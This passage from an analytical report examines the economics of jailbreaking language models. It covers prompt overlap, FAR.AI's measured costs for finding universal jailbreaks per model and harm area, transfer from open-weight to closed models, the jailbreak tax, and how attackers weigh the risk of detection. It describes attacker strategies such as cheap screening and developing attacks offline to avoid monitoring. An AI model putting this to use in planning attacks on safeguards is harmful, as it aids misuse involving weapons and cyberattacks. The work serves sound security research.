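Real collections lie somewhere in between. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, met this problem when they estimated what it costs to find a jailbreak, because ten variations on one trick are worth less than ten different tricks. They measure the overlap ρ between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques that both use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, leaving out techniques that every jailbreak in the pool has. Two jailbreaks with three techniques each, two of them in common, have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. If n jailbreaks are equally good and every pair has the same overlap, their formula for the effective number of different jailbreaks becomes

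effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Using this number in place of 20 gives a rough idea of how fast a portfolio loses its value.

| Overlap between prompts | Effective number out of 20 | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

Even a small overlap more than halves the chance of success. Against GPT-6-Luna, the ten prompts per case from Yin and colleagues' trained attacker did no better than three independent prompts would have. All ten came from the same attacker and aimed at the same case, so a collection from different people using different methods may do better. No study discussed so far measures how strongly prompts from unrelated sources tend to fail together on a new target.

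### The price of searching on the target

Whether transfer is worthwhile also depends on what the attacker would pay to search for an attack directly on the target. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, published such prices for four closed models in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 more that an experienced tester put together by hand.

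The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so the first round used eight requests per area and eliminated combinations that failed on more than half of them. The remaining combinations were tested on 24 new requests per area with the same pass mark, and those that passed were tested on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of an area's requests.

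The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. The hand-made combinations included 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $58 is an average over everything the search found, and it counts near-copies separately. It implies that the 1,000 random combinations cost about $3,700 to test on Grok 4.5. The more relevant figure for an attacker is the cost of finding one reliable jailbreak, which Timm and colleagues estimate roughly as

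cost = price per request × candidates tried before success × requests per candidate,

with a surcharge if the successful candidates resemble each other. Testing a candidate on a few requests before confirming it on about a hundred makes a big difference. Suppose a request costs $0.30, one candidate in 20 is a universal jailbreak, and one in ten passes a first test of eight requests. The attacker then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per candidate on average, or 350 in all, which cost $105. If he ran the full test of 103 requests on every candidate, he would pay $618. The estimates for the real models show a similar gap.

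| Area | Grok 4.5, quick test first | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, quick test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

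FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, while the technical report gives $206. The $24 seems to be the same kind of average as the $58.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the result in all five areas is "over $14,200". Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much to find it. The figure depends on how many combinations they tried, so a model that would break at $15,000 gets the same result as one that would never break. Grok 4.5 has the same bound in biology as the two strongest models, but its biological safeguards may not be equally good.

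The prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they leave out labour, including the expert's time. Yet 77% of the hand-made combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The automated judges missed about 24% of the successes that people recognised, so the true prices may be somewhat lower. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because they cost too much to run across so many combinations. They say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The UK AI Security Institute's experts, who work directly on each system, had broken every system they examined by the end of 2025, so the $14,200 figure applies only to breaking a strong model with the attacks tested, and other methods may have a different price.

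### Where transfer saves money

If the cost of searching directly on a target is D, an attacker can try a transferred prompt first and search only if it fails. He saves D with probability t and pays c for the attempt. If D is more than success is worth, he would never search directly, and the transferred prompt gains him V instead. Its expected benefit is therefore

t × (the smaller of V and D) − c.

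This supports the argument that transfer adds little where direct search is cheap. On Grok 4.5, even a prompt certain to transfer would save only about $100 to $200, or less at the average prices, and few attackers would build a surrogate to save that little.

FAR.AI's data also suggest that jailbreaks transfer most easily to the models where a successful transfer saves the least money. Timm and colleagues don't report a transfer rate, but their counts set limits on it. Of the 500 hand-made combinations, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have been universal for both, though not necessarily in the same area. Between 30% and 60% of those that worked on Grok 4.5 therefore worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would save an attacker $83 to $167 on Gemini's average price of $278. By contrast, none of the 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5,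 random and hand-made together, was universal for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 448 were independent, the true rate would be unlikely to exceed 0.7%, which would save $95 for every $14,200 that direct search would cost. Many of them share techniques, so the uncertainty is larger than this. They may also have worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for a few requests without being universal.

The prices leave out a major risk of direct search, that the attacker gets caught. About one random combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in at least one area. With 40 requests per combination in the first round, an attacker would send more than 600 forbidden requests before finding one, plus those needed to confirm it. If each request had a 0.1% chance of getting the search noticed, he would have a 47% chance of being caught before he used the jailbreak. Transfer avoids most of this risk,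 because the company can't see the attack being developed.

Offline development should therefore be most worthwhile when the target is hard to test prompts on directly but similar to a model the attacker can download. One example is a product with strict account monitoring that is built on an open-weight model, because prompts developed on the base model often still work after fine-tuning. Prompt injection is another example if the attacker can't open an account on the agent he wants to trick. If he can, he may prefer to test on that account and accept the risk of detection.

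### Carrying attacks from open models to the strongest closed ones

An attacker working offline needs a model they can download, and some evidence suggests that prompts developed on such models fail on the best-defended closed ones. The human-written attacks and the suffixes that had beaten Qwen models rarely worked on Claude models, and Meade and colleagues saw almost no transfer even to strictly trained open models.

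In the web-agent experiment, by contrast, testing injections on an open model first at least doubled their success rate on GPT-5. Only 13% of all 630 injections beat GPT-5, compared with 26% of those that had beaten DeepSeek-R1, 38% for GPT-OSS-120B and 57% for Llama 4 Maverick. But some pages in that benchmark were easy to attack whatever the wording, and the attack needed only one click. An attacker who wants GPT-5 to carry out a more complicated instruction, or to answer a forbidden question, should expect a lower rate.

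An attack with a low transfer rate can still be profitable if prompts are cheap to produce. With t at 2%, an attacker needs 35 independent prompts for an even chance of one success. Liao and Sun took about 73 minutes to make each suffix on Llama 2 7B Chat, so 35 would take about 43 hours of computation and cost $86 at an assumed $2 an hour, far below $14,200. However, suffixes from the same search on the same model probably share weaknesses, and with an overlap of 0.25 the chance of success falls from 50% to about 7%. The attacker would also have to send a well-monitored company up to 35 forbidden requests with strange suffixes. These two problems limit this kind of attack more than computation does.

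An attacker can also develop prompts on an easily broken closed model and then use them on a stronger one. The company that runs the weaker model can see the search, so this isn't offline development, but the target's developer can't see it. The results from Grok 4.5 suggest that this wouldn't have worked with FAR.AI's combinations against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Writing new prompts for each target may work better than reusing old ones, as it did for Yin and colleagues' trained attacker.

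### What a success is worth

So far, V has been the value of a good answer. Jailbroken models can give worse answers than they otherwise would, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. The difficulty is measuring it, because few people can say whether an answer about weapons is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They did this with standing instructions, with further training, or by rewording the questions to sound harmful. They then jailbroke the models and counted the correct answers:

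jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without safeguards.

The calculation includes only questions where the jailbreak got past the refusal, so it measures answer quality separately from how often the attack works.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between jailbreaks that were about equally good at getting an answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems. PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, cut that by 91%, to about 8%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the loss was at most 26%. Larger Llama models didn't lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

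Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five science benchmarks. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that searches for text to mislead a company's filters. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested only its models. Their result doesn't flatter the company, though, since they advise developers not to count on this loss as a safeguard.

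The two studies used different models and different attacks, so both can be right. Many of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested were ciphers, which the weaker Claude models often couldn't decode, and that explains part of the improvement with capability. PAIR's losses may come from its rewriting, which can change the question. A more capable target can't recover information that the rewriting removed. In one version of the attack, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have done so. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also kept the best of ten ways of asking, as a careful attacker would, which lowers the measured tax.

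An attacker who chooses prompts that transfer well also tends to avoid the tax. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks based on role-play and similar techniques lowered the performance of models from Sonnet 4 onwards by less than 10%, and GCG suffixes barely lowered it. Complicated ciphers had the highest tax, and ciphers also transfer worst.

Long tasks are an exception. Models lost more on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Errors can also compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right with 92.3% of its usual reliability, it completes the whole procedure 45% as often as usual. At Haiku 4.5's average loss, the figure is about 2%. These figures assume that the steps fail independently and that nobody notices an error along the way.

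In the payoff model, the tax J reduces V to (1 − J)V. But some judges give poor answers low scores or count them as failures, so the rate t they produce already includes part of the tax. Applying the full discount to t would then count that part twice.

Patching reduces V by shortening the time in which a prompt can earn anything. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. Suppose each use of a prompt has a chance d of alerting the company, which then blocks it at once. The attacker gets 1/d uses on average. If an undamaged answer is worth v, his expected total from that target is

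t × v × (1 − J) / d.

With t = 0.4, v = $10, J = 7.7% and d = 2%, this is $185. Raising the tax to 33.1% lowers it to $134, and raising the chance of detection to 10% instead lowers it to $37. Good monitoring would therefore cost this attacker far more than a high tax would. But an attacker who needs only one answer loses nothing if the company patches the prompt the next day.

A patch at one company may not stop an attack prompt from working on another company's models. A prompt that works on several companies' models can therefore earn money for longer, unless the companies share what they find or somebody publishes the prompt.

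### Attackers who reuse what works

Economists of cybercrime have studied the same trade-off for longer. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research separates scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted ones, which take effort for each victim. He told Threatpost in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* that for scalable attacks "the rewards are growing linearly and the costs are growing sub-linearly". A prompt that transfers is scalable because using it on another model costs only c, while one that needs reworking for each model is closer to a targeted attack.

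Scale also limits what attackers do. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that attacks on millions of people must be profitable on average, and that many attacks that work in particular cases are not. An attacker who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts are worth. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley concludes that many technically possible attacks are economically infeasible. By the same reasoning, a proof that some prompt transfers to a strong model doesn't show that anyone would pay to find such a prompt, because the payoff depends on the average t, including all the failures.

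Records of software attacks fit this view. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that a few vulnerabilities account for most attacks, and that the exploit kits sold to criminals contain only three or four exploits each. In one worldwide record, researchers found fewer than 20 attacks on vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, and two of them accounted for two million incidents. Disclosing a vulnerability encourages reuse of the exploit. *Security* (2018) cites a finding that the volume of such attacks then grows by five orders of magnitude. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) cites work by Allodi and Massacci, who call attackers work-averse because they avoid developing new exploits while old ones still pay. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly argues that the most advanced exploits are rare in ordinary break-ins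 because attackers choose the cheapest reliable route, so their rarity doesn't mean they have no value.

Research on software gives stronger support to the prediction that attackers reuse prompts on one model than to the prediction that they carry them between models. An exploit for one version of a program works on nearly every computer that runs that version without a fix, so t is close to 1 and the attacker only has to find more victims. Using a prompt against many customers of the same model is similar, apart from differences between products. Moving a prompt to another company's model is more like trying a Windows exploit on a Mac that shares some code.

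Language models may also make reuse less important. Carlini and colleagues argue that exploits had to reach many victims because finding them was expensive. An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers concentrated on popular software. If a language model can find weaknesses in less popular products at low cost, attackers no longer need each exploit to reach many victims. The same could happen with prompts. Once an attacker has a program that writes a new prompt for every case, C becomes the cost of the program, which remains useful even if any one prompt stops working.

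FAR.AI's experience supports this. Timm and colleagues usually rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expect companies to have blocked the exact texts that circulate widely. They think the underlying mechanism is what transfers. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every area, while others helped on only one of the two models.

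Real misuse provides less evidence about transfer. Jailbreak techniques do circulate, and according to the launch statement, a simple search turns up some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes. Timm and colleagues also cite people using AI models to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group using them in its daily operations, and states using them for cyberattacks. But it's unclear from these descriptions whether anyone took a prompt that worked on one model and used it on another. FAR.AI reasonably warns that an attacker who fails on one model will try several, but he could do so without reusing a prompt. Companies could measure reuse by comparing the attacks they block. If the same unusual text reached two of them within a short time, that would be fairly direct evidence.
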